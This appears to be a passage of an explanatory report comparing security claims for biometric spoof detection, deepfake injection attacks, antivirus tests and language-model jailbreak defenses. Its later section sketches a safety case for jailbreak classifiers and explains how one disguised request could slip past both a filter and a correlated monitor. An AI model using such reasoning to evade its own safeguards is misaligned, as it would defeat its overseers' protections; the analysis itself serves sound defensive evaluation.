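A product must pass Level 1 before attempting Level 2, where iBeta spends up to $300 on materials for each spoof type. iBeta lists silicone, latex and resin masks and 3D animation software as typical Level 2 attacks, so vendors know at least roughly what to expect. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* describes a newer Level 3 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, available first for face systems. According to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*, the identity company Yoti was the first to pass, while several others were still trying.

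iBeta and the FIDO Alliance both base their tests on ISO/IEC's spoofing standards but set very different pass marks. A vendor's statement that a laboratory tested its product to the ISO standard is therefore hard to interpret without the level, the spoof types and the number of successful attacks.

Antivirus tests use far more attacks but give less information about each class. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test of 10,000 files, a product that missed all 20 files from a small malware family but caught everything else would have scored 99.8%, slightly above average, even though a criminal using that family would succeed every time.

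Vendors had about a month to study the malware, so the test isn't designed to isolate files that were new to a particular vendor. AV-Comparatives' older tests of frozen products came closer to this.

### Injection attacks, which the standard left out

When a bank checks a new customer's identity online, an app typically records the customer's face and sends the video to a server. An attacker can install a virtual camera, a program that the app treats as a real camera, and use it to supply a deepfake. The attacker never holds a photograph or mask in front of a sensor, so a detector that looks for paper texture or the edge of a screen may miss the deepfake.

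ISO/IEC's spoofing standard covers only attacks at the sensor. A product could therefore stop every fake in a test under that standard and still be open to injection attacks, which bypass the sensor. A customer would be wrong to assume that the result covers all uses of a fake face.

Standards writers already knew about this class of attack. The first part of the same ISO/IEC series identifies nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, including the data path behind the sensor. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics were studying injection attacks in 2021. Yet ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal for a new standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, stated that no national or international standard for such attacks existed.

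The European standards body CEN published the specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* in November 2024. ISO/IEC is basing its own standard, 25456, on the European one, and plans to publish it in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). If ISO/IEC meets that date, the international standard will arrive about six years after the German studies. Certification would presumably take even longer to cover an attack that nobody had thought of, because the delay would start only when someone discovered it.

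In the meantime, certifiers relied partly on paperwork. Under its January 2025 rules for remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance had vendors document their protection against injection attacks and had laboratories check the documents. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports that the Alliance has since added injection requirements to its certification of biometric components. It also reports that Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, thinks a desk-based review isn't enough. He argues that laboratories need to repeat their tests regularly because assurance fades as attacks change.

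Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* says the new standard brought together biometrics specialists, who estimate error rates, and security specialists, who ask whether the attacker got in. The working draft mostly follows the security specialists. A laboratory needs only one successful attack that it can repeat to find a vulnerability, rather than hundreds of attempts.

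For the middle level of certification, called "substantial", the draft requires evaluators to try at least ten kinds of false data and two ways of injecting them. The evaluation takes 25 person-days. For the highest level, they must try at least 15 kinds and three ways, over at least 30 days. Some of the attacks must not be in the security target, the document that lists the threats the product should stop, so vendors can't prepare as fully as they can for a FIDO test.

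Evaluators also run at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. This limit keeps a vendor from passing with a product that rejects nearly everyone.

To pass, a product must be "resilient to all attacks reaching the level corresponding to the evaluation's level." Read literally, this includes attacks nobody has invented. The evidence is much narrower. A few evaluators may have spent only 25 days trying ten kinds of false data.

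A product can also pass after an attack has fooled it if the attack scores above the certified level, because the draft treats such an attack as a residual risk. The vendor may keep the evaluation report private, so a customer could see that the product passed without learning of the attack. FIDO laboratories likewise give their reports only to the vendor and the Alliance, and only the vendor may share them further.

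### Safety cases for jailbreak defenses

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and railways. A language-model developer could write one using the kinds of evidence that Anthropic has published about its classifiers. It might argue that:

1. A user needs detailed answers to many questions to make a dangerous weapon, and therefore needs a universal jailbreak.
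2. Finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours of expert work.
3. Few people with the necessary skill and motive will spend that long, and the developer will ban many who try.
4. If someone succeeds anyway, the developer will notice and repair the defense before the attacker gets much help.

The first step could fail if one answer supplied the only part the attacker couldn't work out alone. The second relies on failed red-team campaigns, but a new class of jailbreak might take far less time to find. The fourth could fail if the attacker keeps the method private.

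An unknown attack can also defeat several steps at once. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that an attacker finds a quick way past the filter, and a 10% chance that monitoring misses an attacker who gets through. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But monitoring may rely on the same signs of a harmful request as the filter, so a disguise that gets past one may get past the other. The chance of both failures could then be close to 10%. Adding layers of defense strengthens the argument only if different attacks defeat them.

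A safety case can have an advantage over a certificate if the developer states in advance what would invalidate the case. In this example, a red team that found a universal jailbreak in 200 hours would refute the second step. Herley asked for conditions of this kind. The developer could also agree to repeat the tests whenever somebody publishes a new automated attack, which would address Allgrove's concern.

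### Three claims side by side

Developers and testers publish claims that differ in the attacker assumed, the effort measured and the attacks covered. The table compares one claim from each field.

| | Spoof detection | Malware detection | Jailbreak defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | FIDO's stricter component certificate | AV-Comparatives' malware test | Anthropic's test of its latest classifier system |
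| Claim | At most 10 of 150 attempts succeeded with each of 14 spoof types | 20 products protected against an average of 99.79% of 10,000 malicious files | Red teamers found no universal jailbreak |
| Attacker | Laboratory staff using recipes the vendor has received | Malware authors who could not adapt their files during the test | Red teamers who could adapt their attacks |
| Effort | Up to a week per attack | Not measured | More than 1,700 hours |
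| Date | The date of the product's test, under rules from January 2025 | March 2026 | Published in January 2026 |
| Scope | Easy and moderately difficult fakes shown to the sensor | Files collected before the test, run against updated products | Jailbreaks that get all eight target questions answered |

Another laboratory could challenge the FIDO result by repeating the test. If 40 of 150 gelatin fingerprints succeeded, compared with five in the first laboratory's test, the certificate would be in serious doubt. A difference of two or three would mean little, because ISO/IEC warns that results vary between testers. Someone with the same files and product versions could also repeat the AV-Comparatives test to check its score, though a product that relies on its vendor's servers might no longer behave as it did in March.

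Anthropic's claim reports the result of one search. It would be false if the test logs contained an overlooked success. A universal jailbreak discovered later would not refute it, only the much stronger claim that the system has none.

A new attack class would not refute any of the three claims in the table, because none of them covers it. The broader pass condition in ISO/IEC's draft covers every injection attack up to a stated level of effort, so a new method that worked repeatedly within that level would refute it. This makes the condition more useful to a buyer worried about unknown attacks, provided the buyer remembers that it could still be refuted.

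How easily anyone can refute a certificate's claim also depends on how evaluators score attacks. The same attack could score 38 if they decide one expert could create it, or 40 if they decide it needed experts in two unrelated fields. A score of 38 would make the product fail at the substantial level, while at 40 the attack would become a residual risk and the product would pass. Evaluators can limit such disputes by agreeing on how to score expertise before they know which attacks will work.
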